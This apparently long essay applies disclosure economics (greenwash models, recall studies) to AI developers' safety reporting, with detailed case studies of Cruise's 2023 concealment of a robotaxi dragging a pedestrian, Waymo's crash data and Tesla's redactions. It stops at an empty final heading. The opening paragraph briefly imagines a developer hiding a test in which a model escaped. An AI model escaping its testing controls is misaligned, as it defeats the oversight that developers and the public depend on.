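Lyon and Maxwell studied companies that advertise their environmental record, but they say their analysis applies to any field where an incomplete account might look hypocritical. They define greenwash as publishing good news about a company's performance while withholding the bad, which can create an overly favorable image even if every statement is true. In one case they cite, US electric utilities that joined a voluntary program reported falling greenhouse gas emissions from 1995 to 2003 while their actual emissions rose. The program let them report only their successful projects. An AI developer would be doing much the same if it published the tests its models passed but left out the one in which a model escaped.

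Activists often attack greenwashers more fiercely than companies that make no environmental claims. The oil company BP, which advertised its investments in renewable energy, won a mock award for greenwash in 2002, while Exxon, which was openly skeptical about climate change, attracted less attention. Lyon and Maxwell examine how such attacks affect disclosure.

In their model, a company has two activities, which here could be two AI models under test. Each activity succeeds with probability r. The manager learns each outcome with probability θ and wants to maximize the company's market value. The manager can withhold facts but can't lie. If the company announces a success without accounting for both activities, an activist investigates and may expose a hidden failure. The activist doesn't investigate a company that announces nothing.

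The threat matters only when the manager knows of one success and one failure. In this example, a success adds 100 to the company's value, a failure adds nothing, and the manager has a 50% chance of learning each outcome. The table compares two companies, one with an 80% chance of success in each activity and one with a 40% chance. The penalty is the average cost of greenwashing, allowing for the chance that nobody discovers it. Investors correctly anticipate what each company will do.

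| What the company publishes | r = 0.8, no penalty | r = 0.8, penalty of 100 | r = 0.4, no penalty | r = 0.4, penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the success | 167 | 80 | 125 | 40 |
| Both outcomes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Nothing | 133 | 127 | 50 | 50 |

Without a penalty, both companies greenwash. With a penalty, the company that investors expect to do badly publishes both outcomes, because a success would improve their opinion of it and they already expect a failure. The company that investors expect to do well publishes nothing, because a success would barely improve their opinion and a failure would damage it badly. At this level of penalty, a company publishes nothing if r is above 1/(2 − θ), which is about 0.67 here.

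The most common reply to the argument that safety competition encourages concealment is that a company with a strong safety brand has more to lose if it is caught hiding a failure. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, the prospect of that loss stops companies from telling half-truths, but it doesn't make a company with a good reputation tell the whole truth. They warn that such companies may "clam up".

Two features of the model limit what it implies for AI developers. First, r is both the company's real chance of success and what investors believe that chance to be, so the result applies to a deserved reputation, not one gained only through advertising. Second, a company in the model that publishes nothing has made no claims, whereas a developer that advertises its safety already has, so leaving out an incident is greenwash and carries the penalty. To avoid the penalty, the developer would have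 to stop advertising safety, or at least replace checkable claims about test results with vague ones about its values. The threat of exposure could therefore reduce what developers publish about safety, including good news.

Better internal monitoring can increase disclosure. If the manager learns each outcome 90% of the time, the cutoff rises to about 0.91, and the company with an 80% chance of success now publishes both outcomes because it can no longer pass off silence as ignorance. But in the model, the manager has no reason to install the monitoring, since it only makes silence more suspicious. Lyon and Maxwell cite research by Magali Delmas, which found that many US companies declined to adopt an environmental management standard because they wanted to limit public access to internal information.

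Some evidence suggests that pressure does increase disclosure from companies in risky industries. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil in 1989, major oil companies on average doubled the space devoted to environmental matters in their annual reports, according to a study by Dennis Patten that Lyon and Maxwell discuss. The added space didn't necessarily contain more admissions. Still, the model predicts such an increase for companies that the public expects trouble from, and the break-ins of 2026 may have moved AI developers closer to that group.

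Penalties for silence can also backfire in other ways. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who must pay damages to buyers if caught hiding an estimate of an asset's value. In the model, raising either the damages or the chance of detection makes the seller disclose less often, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing. This would apply to an AI developer whose contracts promised customers payment for hidden incidents, but not to one whose only penalty was a ruined reputation, because the loss of reputation wouldn't compensate customers.

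Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, find that companies publish less good news when they risk lawsuits for hiding bad news, presumably because silence now reassures investors. They still think stricter law may be an efficient way to get information to investors. Penalties for lying may have the opposite effect. Janssen and Roy (2019), in *Regulating Product Communication*, find that higher fines for false claims about quality can give competing companies an incentive to disclose too much. These models suggest that a penalty's effect depends on what it punishes and who receives the money, and that a larger penalty for concealment doesn't always lead to more disclosure.

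### The burden of a good reputation

Car recalls can help show whether failures hurt well-regarded companies more. *The liability of good reputation* (Rhee and Haunschild, 2006) sets out two opposing claims about how the US car market reacts to recalls. A good reputation could be a disadvantage, because a defect violates buyers' expectations more when the car is well regarded. It could also be an advantage, for instance if buyers dismissed the defect as a rare lapse. The title points to the first claim. If that claim holds for AI, a good reputation for safety raises L in the decision rule.

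A larger loss might lead a company to prevent failures as well as to hide them. Rhee (2009), in *Does Reputation Contribute to Reducing Organizational Errors*, argued that carmakers have stronger motives to learn from their mistakes when their reputation for quality is either weak or strong. The recall data fitted this argument, as carmakers with middling reputations were less successful at reducing defects. This supports the hope that safety brands lead to safer products. It is weaker evidence about candor, because the number of recalls depends on how readily a company admits to defects as well as on how many it has.

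Astvansh, Wang and Wei (2022) provide more direct evidence on candor in *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls*. They treat voluntary recalls as safety failures a company acknowledges, and find that the volume of news coverage affects how many it makes. This effect is weaker when the media rate the manufacturer's products well. Both findings hold only for severe defects, and neither holds for mandatory recalls. A good reputation thus seems to protect managers from outside pressure in decisions where they have discretion. On this evidence, AI developers with the best safety reputations might be the least responsive to press coverage of their failures.

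The comparison with AI is loose, since cars fail in their owners' hands. It is also unclear whether the developer's reputation or the model's matters more. Majid and Rhee (2018), in *Firm/product reputation and new-product recalls*, found that a product's reputation can have the opposite effect to its maker's. The same incident might harm a developer known for care differently from one whose model is known for reliability.

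### When rivals gain from keeping buyers in the dark

Rival developers may share an interest in keeping buyers uninformed, although the case for openness assumed that they want each other's failures known. *Competition and Disclosure* (Board, 2009) shows that, even when disclosure is free, competition can prevent the unraveling that would lead every company to disclose its quality, so that only high-quality companies do. Laws that require disclosure can then promote competition and help consumers at the expense of companies' profits.

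In a related National Bureau of Economic Research paper, V. Joseph Hotz and a co-author explain why a company may withhold information even if disclosure is free and its product is good. When products differ in several ways and customers want different things, more information can make customers quicker to switch over price, which intensifies price competition and lowers profits.

Suppose half of customers believe developer A is safer and the other half believe developer B is. Each developer can charge the customers who favor it an extra $10 a month. If both published complete incident records and the records were alike, customers would choose on price and the extra $10 would disappear. Both developers therefore have a reason to withhold their records, even if neither record is bad and they have no agreement to keep quiet. Advertising makes the problem worse, because each company has spent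 money convincing customers that it is safer, and the comparison would undo that belief.

The argument is weaker if incident records differ a lot. A developer with a much better record than its rivals would gain customers from a comparison, and could charge them more. Frontier developers also compete on more than price, and a customer that needs the most capable model may not switch to save $10. Even in Board's model, the best companies may disclose, so an attentive buyer can learn something about the companies that don't.

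Board's result supports a legal duty to disclose, but Polinsky and Shavell's shows how such a duty could lead companies to learn less about their products. The two are compatible if the law also requires companies to investigate their products. Polinsky and Shavell say that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if a government could perfectly regulate how much companies find out, but that in practice regulators know too little to do this well. The US rules they cite require specific tests, such as whether a bicycle's brakes will stop a 150-pound rider, but don't cover heavier riders or the durability of the brake cables.

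## Cruise and the October 2023 crash

Cruise advertised safety heavily. After one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, its managers argued by message over what to disclose. The company later released those messages, so we can check, almost hour by hour, whether the advertising influenced what Cruise left out.

### What Cruise told the public in 2023

Early in the year, Cruise (2023) published a safety record for its first million driverless miles. It reported 54% fewer collisions overall than human drivers in similar conditions, 92% fewer in which its car was the primary contributor, and 73% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. Five of its 36 collisions involved pedestrians, cyclists or other people outside a vehicle. Cruise said that in all five, the person had touched a stationary car and nobody reported an injury.

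In July the company bought a full page in the New York Times and in several local newspapers, with the headline "Humans are terrible drivers" in red. The advertisement set the 92% figure beside the 42,795 Americans killed in car crashes the year before (Dnistran, 2023, *Cruise Ad Saying Humans Are Terrible Drivers Draws Criticism*). Another line read "Cruise driverless cars are designed to save lives" (Posky, *Cruise Ad Insults Human Drivers, Gets Criticized*). The campaign came shortly before a 10 August vote on a permit to sell rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, so Cruise was using safety claims to win the permit as well as customers. Joan Claybrook, who ran the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, in the late 1970s, called the product "unproven and unsafe".

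On 27 September, Cruise's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* (2023) raised the three figures to 65%, 94% and 74%. The comparison relied on a University of Michigan study, supported by Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors (GM), which put the crash rate of human ride-hail drivers in the city at 64.9 per million miles. Cruise worked out the other two benchmarks itself, according to its *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark*. The company assumed that human drivers were the primary contributor in half of their crashes, or 32.45 per million miles, and counted 11.76 crashes per million miles with a meaningful risk of injury.

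A 94% reduction from 32.45 collisions per million miles leaves about two, and a 74% reduction from 11.76 leaves about three. The most impressive figures therefore depended on a few collisions and on Cruise's judgment of who had caused them. They also counted only collisions, so what a robotaxi did after hitting someone would not have changed them.

### From the crash to the 6:45 a.m. meeting

Five days after the new figures came out, at 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing against the signal at 5th and Market Streets and fled. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her at about 18.6 miles per hour. The robotaxi stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on about 20 feet with her underneath, reaching 7.7 miles per hour.

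The fullest account of what Cruise did next comes from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and GM hired to investigate. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides in the state. In an appendix, the engineering consultancy Exponent concludes that the software misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. But an attentive human would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. The dragging was therefore the part of the crash where the robotaxi clearly did worse than the human drivers Cruise compared it to in its advertising.

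Early news stories blamed the robotaxi and did not mention the Nissan, partly because the fire department's statement had left it out. Cruise knew these stories were wrong. Within minutes of the crash it had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman first, though the video ended before the robotaxi dragged her. Staff slowed the video down to make a 21-second clip for reporters. Shortly after midnight they drafted a line to give reporters as background, saying the robotaxi "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The press statement followed at 12:53 a.m.

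Quinn Emanuel found that the people who wrote these did not yet know about the dragging. Others had at least some of the evidence. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. A 45-second video of the whole event was ready by 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not alert anyone to it until 6:28. Fortune (2024) reports that investigators could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistance team had seen that evening.

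Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, sent the first internal message about the dragging at 3:45 a.m., in a chat channel with 77 employees. According to the transcription in Dan Luu's detailed notes on the report, Wood wrote that the car had stopped beside the other vehicle but then "drives forward another 1-2 car lengths". A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car while it moved. "I believe so", Wood replied. At 6:00 a.m. more than 100 people joined a crisis meeting where the car's movement was discussed.

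The senior leadership team met at 6:45. Chief executive Kyle Vogt, vice president of communications Aaron McLear, and others considered adding the dragging to the press statement but decided against it. One person told the investigators the leaders had reasoned that "we would lose credibility by editing a previously agreed upon statement". McLear wanted to avoid another round of news stories, and later wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". Another employee described the leaders as leaning toward not sharing "unless we're backed into a corner".

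Well into the afternoon, staff kept showing reporters the 21-second clip and giving them the background line about the complete stop. CNBC, ABC News and others published versions of the line. The press statement had been incomplete, but this line was false, and senior communications staff knew by then that the car had moved. Cruise dropped the line only on 13 October, after an employee showed it to a company lawyer.

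### What each audience saw

Cruise withheld footage from the press. Whether the common claim that it withheld footage also holds for regulators depends on the agency and the date.

| Audience on 3 October | Video | What Cruise said about the dragging | When the audience had the full video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporters | A clip that stopped at the impact | That the car had stopped immediately | Not from Cruise that month, as far as the investigation records |
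| Mayor's office, 10:05 a.m. | The full video, with connection problems | Nothing | Saw it that morning, perhaps not clearly |
| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | The full video, which cut out before the dragging | Nothing | 1:40 p.m. the same day |
| Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and highway patrol, 11:30 a.m. | Disputed | Nothing | 13 October |
| CPUC, by telephone, about 12:30 p.m. | None; the two sides disagree about whether Cruise offered it | Nothing | 19 October |
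| City transport, police and fire officials, 3:30 p.m. | The full video, several times | Confirmed it when officials asked | Saw it at the meeting |

Before the NHTSA meeting, Alicia Fenrick, a deputy general counsel, called the car's second movement the "Biggest issue candidly", and the team prepared an answer in case the regulators raised it. The team planned to play the full video without explaining it. But Wood was presenting from home over a poor connection, and the video kept freezing or going blank. A company lawyer wrote afterwards that it had cut out before the car started moving again. Nobody from Cruise described the second movement to the regulators, and the team later marked its prepared answer "[Not discussed]".

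It is still uncertain what the DMV saw an hour later. In its suspension order, the DMV said that the footage ended when the car first stopped. All but one of the Cruise participants told Quinn Emanuel that Wood had played the full video, again with interruptions, and the other remembered it as the DMV did. A forensic check of Wood's computer was inconclusive. The meeting agenda linked to a 12-second clip that stopped before the robotaxi hit the woman.

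On 13 October, Cruise showed the DMV a longer recording that lacked the camera angles that showed the impact and the movement most clearly. An official objected, "this is not the video we saw, where is the 9 camera view?" The objection doesn't settle whether the DMV had seen the full video on 3 October, because the full video had nine camera views and, according to Luu's notes, so did the 12-second clip. Quinn Emanuel thought that Cruise had probably played, or tried to play, the full video, but that the DMV had left without understanding that the car had dragged anyone.

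The meeting with city officials shows how much Cruise's disclosure depended on the video connection. The video played smoothly, and an official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it. Cruise said yes and answered further questions. Two of its four representatives were seeing the full video for the first time, and one compared the moment the car moved again to a "jolt of lightning".

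Internet trouble can't explain why Cruise's first written reports left out the dragging. NHTSA requires a description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" within a day of certain crashes. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted Cruise's report, and Fenrick, who did know, approved it. Colleagues softened "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian". Cruise filed the report at 2:37 p.m. on 3 October, about an hour after it sent NHTSA the full video. In its ten-day report, the company said it had no updates. Only the third report, in early November, mentioned that the car had pulled the woman forward. Cruise added this at GM's urging and over the objection of one of its own lawyers.

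### How the dragging came to light

Aaron Peskin, president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, told a Forbes reporter on 4 October that the robotaxi had dragged the woman 20 feet or more. The reporter asked Cruise to comment and show the video. Cruise did not respond, again to avoid more coverage, and stopped showing video to the press. Forbes published Peskin's account on 6 October, apparently the first public report of the dragging.

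The DMV wrote in its suspension order that it had learned of the movement from another government agency, which it did not name. By that time NHTSA had a copy of the full video, and several city departments had watched it. It is unclear how Peskin knew.

Quinn Emanuel's account of how the facts came out mentions no competitor. Waymo, the other large robotaxi company in San Francisco, stood to gain commercially from a rival's failure but presumably had no access to the footage. Officials were the outsiders who discovered the dragging, and some of them learned about it because Cruise showed it to them. There is no sign that competition made exposure more likely in this case.

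Cruise first described the dragging to the public on 24 October, 21 minutes after the DMV announced it was suspending the company's permits. Its blog post said Cruise had "proactively shared information" with the DMV, the CPUC and NHTSA, including the full video. The CPUC later called this misleading because it had received the video only on 19 October, in response to a formal request.

### What it cost

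| Date | Consequence | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits | The car's behavior, and Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging |
| October and November 2023 | Cruise stops driverless service nationwide and recalls 950 driving systems | To rebuild public trust, and to correct the collision response |
| By January 2024 | The chief executive, chief product officer and vice president of communications leave, as do nine others, including leaders in legal and government affairs; Cruise cuts 24% of its staff | For the nine, Cruise's deficient response to the crash |
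| June 2024 | The CPUC approves a $112,500 settlement | Incomplete information and misleading public comments |
| September 2024 | NHTSA imposes a $1.5 million penalty | Incomplete crash reports |
| November 2024 | Cruise agrees to a $500,000 criminal fine | Providing a false record to NHTSA |
| December 2024 | GM stops funding Cruise's robotaxi service | The time and money needed to expand, and growing competition |

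The three fines come to about $2.1 million, and all of them punished incomplete or false reporting rather than the crash. They are the part of the concealment penalty that is easiest to measure, and for a subsidiary of GM they were small. (Cruise had first offered the CPUC $75,000.)

Losing the right to operate did far more damage, but it is hard to say how much of that damage the omission caused. The DMV gave two grounds for the suspension. The first was that the cars might respond dangerously when a pedestrian was involved, and it would have applied even if Cruise had described everything at the first meeting. There are signs that the second ground weighed heavily. A highway patrol official told Cruise that his colleagues felt "punked". A political consultant working for Cruise passed on word from the governor's office that the DMV was furious because it did not believe it had seen the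 full video. GM withdrew more than a year later and gave commercial reasons, so the crash can be at most part of the explanation.

Cruise eventually received some credit for candor. The U.S. Department of Justice agreed to defer prosecution for three years, partly, it said, because Cruise had investigated itself thoroughly, published the findings and volunteered facts that prosecutors would not otherwise have had.

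### Why Cruise left the dragging out

Anger at the press is the best-documented motive. Prashanthi Raman, a vice president for government affairs, wrote on the night of the crash that the company was "under siege" and "drowning". Cruise later counted 165 pieces of coverage and more than 2,500 social media mentions, its largest spike for any incident. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the leaders had fixated on correcting the story that their car had caused the crash. Their complaint was fair, because the early stories left out the Nissan. But anger at the press doesn't explain why Cruise kept silent about the dragging, since one statement could have covered both the dragging and the Nissan. McLear's wish to protect the company's reputation by avoiding another round of stories does explain the silence.

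The evidence that Cruise was protecting its safety claim is more circumstantial. At 6:25 a.m. Gil West, the chief operating officer, told Vogt and five other leaders that the car had moved one or two lengths after the collision. According to Luu's notes, Vogt responded by asking whether to simulate what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's position, saying "I think that might be quite powerful." West suspected that it would have stopped without hitting the woman. So within minutes of hearing about the movement, the chief executive was considering how to show that a robotaxi would have driven better than the human, which was the message of the July advertisement. But West had not said in his note that the woman was under the car, and Vogt may not have realized that yet. Luu adds that the blog post of 24 October appears to have included such a simulation.

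Permission for Cruise to expand its San Francisco fleet was also at stake that morning. The DMV's director had already arranged to visit the company's offices on 3 October to discuss the expansion.

On the other hand, the messages that Quinn Emanuel quotes are mostly about headlines and fault, with nothing about the advertisements or what a competitor might gain. A company that had never advertised its safety would also have wanted to rebut a false story that it had run someone over. The two motives are hard to separate because Cruise made the same argument in its rebuttal and its advertisement, that the human driver was the danger. In a full account of the crash, the events up to the impact would have supported that argument and the events after it would have undermined it.

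Cruise's poor handling of regulators explains much of what happened in the meetings. The company sent different people to each one, and some had never watched the full video. Its chief legal officer said he went into the DMV meeting without knowing about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel wrote that there was "no captain of the ship". It also argued, reasonably, that a company intent on deceiving regulators would be unlikely to send the video to NHTSA the same afternoon and play it repeatedly for city officials.

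Confusion is a weaker explanation for what employees did once they noticed that regulators had missed the car's second movement. After the DMV meeting, Fenrick told Raman that her bigger concern was that "no regulator has really clued in" to that movement. Neither went back to the DMV to explain it. Other employees recalled hearing that a participant had said "we dodged a bullet".

The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. That conclusion has looked less secure since November 2024, when Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The two don't flatly contradict each other, because Cruise applied the firm's conclusion to the spoken briefings of 3 October in its summary, while the charge concerned a written report.

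The law firm that wrote the report had both Cruise and GM as clients, as the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*. The report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's, even though GM pressed for the fuller account in November. Smith considers the treatment of the press the worst part. Cruise misled the public, at some point intentionally, and Smith thinks the report gives compelling details of this while "pulling its punches" in its conclusion. Smith also objects to the heavy redactions in Exponent's analysis, which hide even the number of cameras on the car. Smith concedes that competitors would probably like to know such things, but thinks hiding more looked especially bad for a company in Cruise's position. Rivalry may have directly reduced what Cruise disclosed here.

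Luu is more forgiving of Cruise, arguing that the conduct the report condemns is normal in the technology industry and probably more open than that of most large technology firms. If so, Cruise's mistake was partly bringing that industry's habits into one where regulators expect companies to volunteer what they know. Luu quotes a former self-driving executive who suggests that companies become terrible at handling incidents if they can cover up small ones until a big one happens.

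Cruise deliberately kept the dragging from the public to limit the damage to its reputation. Its failure to tell regulators seems to have begun with disorganization, after which several people left a misunderstanding uncorrected. Safety advertising probably made the dragging more awkward to admit, but the evidence does not show that Cruise would have disclosed it without such advertising.

### The decision rule at 6:45 a.m.

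Under the rule set out at the start, a company loses less by disclosing when p, the chance of outside discovery, exceeds (L − B)/(L + K). Cruise's leaders had good reason to think p was high. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Firefighters had lifted the car off the woman, and bystanders had posted video of where it came to rest. At 6:56 a.m. an engineer warned colleagues that anyone could work out how far the car had traveled by comparing that video with Cruise's own footage. The company also planned to show the dragging to several government agencies that day, and its staff worried that the city's transport agency would leak to the media.

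If discovery is certain, silence costs L + K and disclosure costs L − B. The loss from the incident (L) is the same either way, so disclosure is cheaper if there is any concealment penalty (K) or candor reward (B). Even with a 90% chance of discovery and no candor reward, silence is cheaper on average only if K is less than one ninth of L, or less than $10 million for a $90 million loss.

Advertising safety should have favored disclosure under these conditions. It may have raised L, but L hardly mattered, and it would have raised K by giving the public and regulators more reason to resent a cover-up. Cruise still kept quiet, which counts against the idea that a company with a safety brand will disclose because it has more to lose from being caught, at least when the people deciding are tired, angry and in a hurry.

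The leaders may have been hoping to delay disclosure rather than keep the dragging secret permanently. Suppose that admitting it would have cost $90 million at the height of the coverage and $60 million once reporters had lost interest. If discovery was certain, waiting would have cost $60 million plus K, the penalty for concealment, so waiting was better if K was below $30 million. McLear's concern about the news cycle fits this calculation, as does the plan to hold back unless "backed into a corner". On this view, the leaders judged the loss from disclosure sensibly but badly underestimated K, perhaps because they thought they owed the press nothing.

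The statement Cruise had already published was another obstacle, and the rule leaves it out. Cruise released it within four hours of the crash, before its leaders knew about the dragging, and they then treated a correction as an admission that the first version could not be trusted. Yet at 6:45 a.m. the statement was less than six hours old, and Cruise could truthfully have said that it had just received the full video. It could no longer say that when Forbes called two days later.

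## How Waymo and Tesla handle crash information

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and Tesla both sell robotaxi rides and cite statistics to argue that their technology is safer than a human driver. Waymo publishes detailed crash data, while Tesla kept its descriptions of robotaxi crashes from the public for most of the service's first year. A federal order requires both companies to report certain crashes to NHTSA, the road-safety regulator. Competition therefore mainly affects what a company adds to those reports, how it explains them and what it redacts.

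### What Waymo publishes

Waymo's safety website reports how far its cars have driven without a human driver and compares their crashes with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo's figures through March 2026 cover about 221 million miles in five areas and show 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse, or 47 fewer crashes. That implies about three such crashes for Waymo's cars and about 50 for human drivers. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the latest update covers more than 270 million miles through June and puts the reduction at 95%.

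Two additional serious crashes would have lowered the March figure only to 90%, so it is much more robust than Cruise's claims were. Waymo also counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, according to its statement quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). Cruise had relied on its own judgments about fault.

Waymo is required to file the crash reports, and it adds its mileage, a human benchmark and data files that anyone can download. In its release notes, Waymo (2025) says the files now include results by type of crash. Outsiders can use them to check how Waymo calculated a crash rate from its federal reports, but they have to rely on Waymo's mileage figures. Waymo says on its website that it is "voluntarily" sharing its safety data, which is true of the analysis but not of the underlying crash reports.

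Hawkins reported in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates considered Waymo's data incomplete. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so data from older miles may reflect a product that no longer exists.

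### Failures that are not crashes

The comparison covers only crashes, which is its biggest limitation for studying incidents. Several of Waymo's worst failures in 2025 and 2026 involved no collision.

In Atlanta and Austin, Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025 and said it had finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The agency said most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

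Waymo's cars also drove into active freeway construction zones in May 2026. The company stopped freeway rides nationwide, then recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). It began restoring the rides in late July. On 5 November, three more cars entered a closed stretch of Highway 101 near San Francisco. Around the same time, a driver filmed a Waymo trying to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's DMV then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working.

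In each of these cases a car presumably acted outside the limits Waymo had set for it, which makes the event an incident even though the car hit nobody. Waymo's headline figure still improved, from a 91% reduction in serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles (Fortune, 2026) to a later 95% over 270 million. A fleet can crash rarely and still handle school buses badly, and a customer who looked only at the crash comparison would not have learned about the problem with buses.

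Regulators and bystanders seem to have been mainly responsible for revealing these failures. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), the freeway ban took effect on 11 November, but the DMV did not announce it until 17 November, and Waymo issued a statement that day. In the statement, Waymo emphasized that the events at the construction site had caused no injuries or collisions. Waymo left the announcement of the ban to the regulator, but it also paused freeway rides in other states, which California's order did not require.

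Waymo describes actual crashes more fully. In July 2026, for example, a car making a U-turn in Miami Beach hit a cyclist, and the bicycle flew into the front of a Waymo that had already stopped. The cyclist went to the hospital with serious injuries. Waymo's report to NHTSA, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, describes this sequence. Without the narrative, readers would know only that a crash involving a Waymo and a cyclist had ended in a hospital visit. A company whose cars are often blameless has good reason to publish such narratives.

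### What Tesla redacted

Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold its crash narratives as confidential business information, which the agency's rules allow. In February 2026, Tesla was the only autonomous-vehicle operator that redacted them completely, according to EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026). Waymo and three other companies published theirs.

Tesla also requested confidentiality when NHTSA asked it for more information. In July 2025, the agency sent Tesla questions about its new robotaxi service in Austin, Texas. Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025) reported that no public version of the answers was available. On 9 March 2026, Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) sought confidentiality for material about eight reported crashes.

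Two months later Tesla refiled its older reports without the confidentiality label on the narratives, according to Electrek, a news site that had repeatedly criticized the redactions. The public could now read the narratives for all 17 crashes that the robotaxi service had recorded between July 2025 and March 2026.

Most of the crashes were minor. EVwire, which published the full set, calculated an average speed of 5.9 miles per hour and found no major injuries. In several, another vehicle hit a stationary Tesla. Two of the narratives were more awkward for Tesla because a remote operator had been driving. In one, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, the operator took over after the safety monitor in the car asked for help, then sped up and drove over a curb into a metal fence.

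Before the release, outsiders could count Tesla's crashes but could not tell what had caused them. EVXL estimated in February that the robotaxis crashed between 3.5 and nearly nine times as often as human drivers, depending on the benchmark. Such a count includes both a robotaxi that drives into a fence and one that is hit by a bus while parked. The narratives therefore probably made Tesla look better than critics had assumed, and if unraveling held, a company in that position would publish early.

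Tesla took about ten months to publish its crash narratives. Perhaps few riders drew any conclusion from its silence. Tesla may also have withheld all 17 narratives to keep the two remote-driving crashes private, since publishing only the other 15 would have drawn attention to the missing two. *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026) calls the reason for Tesla's change of mind unclear, so it would be a guess to credit pressure from competitors.

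### Tesla's safety statistics

The safety figures that Tesla promotes mostly concern a different product, the driver assistance it sells to car owners as Full Self-Driving (Supervised). This is a Level 2 system, so the software can steer and brake, but a human must supervise it constantly. In a filing with California's CPUC, Tesla (2025) said that a driver is seven times less likely to have an accident when the system is engaged. Fortune also cites Tesla's figure of one crash per 6.36 million miles driven with its driver-assistance technology in the third quarter of 2025.

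Both numbers measure a human and a computer driving together, so they don't show how safely the computer would drive alone. Drivers also choose when to switch the system on, so the comparison may partly reflect easier roads.

In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) described "serious statistical problems" with Tesla's safety data. It also cited former employees who had labeled video from the cars and recalled seeing Teslas hit a concrete wall and nearly hit children. Electrek objects that Tesla has never released comprehensive data on how often drivers have to take over from the system. Waymo regularly publishes this kind of data, partly because California requires it of companies with autonomous-vehicle permits. The requirement doesn't apply to Tesla's Level 2 cars because they don't count as autonomous under California law.

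The two companies' figures can't show which has the safer robotaxi, because Waymo's cover cars with nobody at the wheel, while Tesla's cover cars with an owner at the wheel who is supposed to be paying attention.

### The crash data in the Benavides case

A lawsuit over a 2019 crash in Florida shows in more detail how Tesla handled information that could hurt it. A Tesla using Autopilot, an earlier driver-assistance system, ran past the end of a road and hit a parked truck. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, as they stood beside the truck.

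The plaintiffs wanted the data the car had recorded just before the impact, but Tesla repeatedly denied having it. The plaintiffs recovered the car's Autopilot computer from the Florida Highway Patrol and had a pseudonymous hacker examine a copy of its contents. Within minutes he found the missing record, which the system had marked for deletion but not erased, according to TechSpot's *Hacker's intervention exposes Tesla crash records, shifts legal precedent*. The data showed that Autopilot had registered the pedestrians and that Tesla had received the record from the car.

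Tesla said it had made a mistake and hadn't thought the evidence was there, according to a report carried by Value The Markets. Drawing on the trial transcripts, Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025) concluded that the company had deliberately withheld the data to blame the driver. In either case, the plaintiffs spent years without evidence that Tesla had once received.

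In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla a third responsible and ordered it to pay about $242 million, most of it in punitive damages. We can't tell how much of the award reflected the missing data, because the jury also heard that Tesla had failed to limit Autopilot to suitable roads and had given it a misleading name (Marquette Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). Tesla later asked the court to throw out the verdict.

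The plaintiffs helped expose the data, and competitors played no visible part. The plaintiffs told The Spokesman-Review that they had turned down a large confidential settlement because they wanted the public to know what had happened. Accepting it might have left the record hidden.

The case may also make future discovery more likely. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous-vehicle safety, says in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) that a memory card behind a Tesla's dashboard can hold data going back to the day of purchase. Extracting the data is "super painful", but lawyers now know it exists.

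### How the companies attack each other

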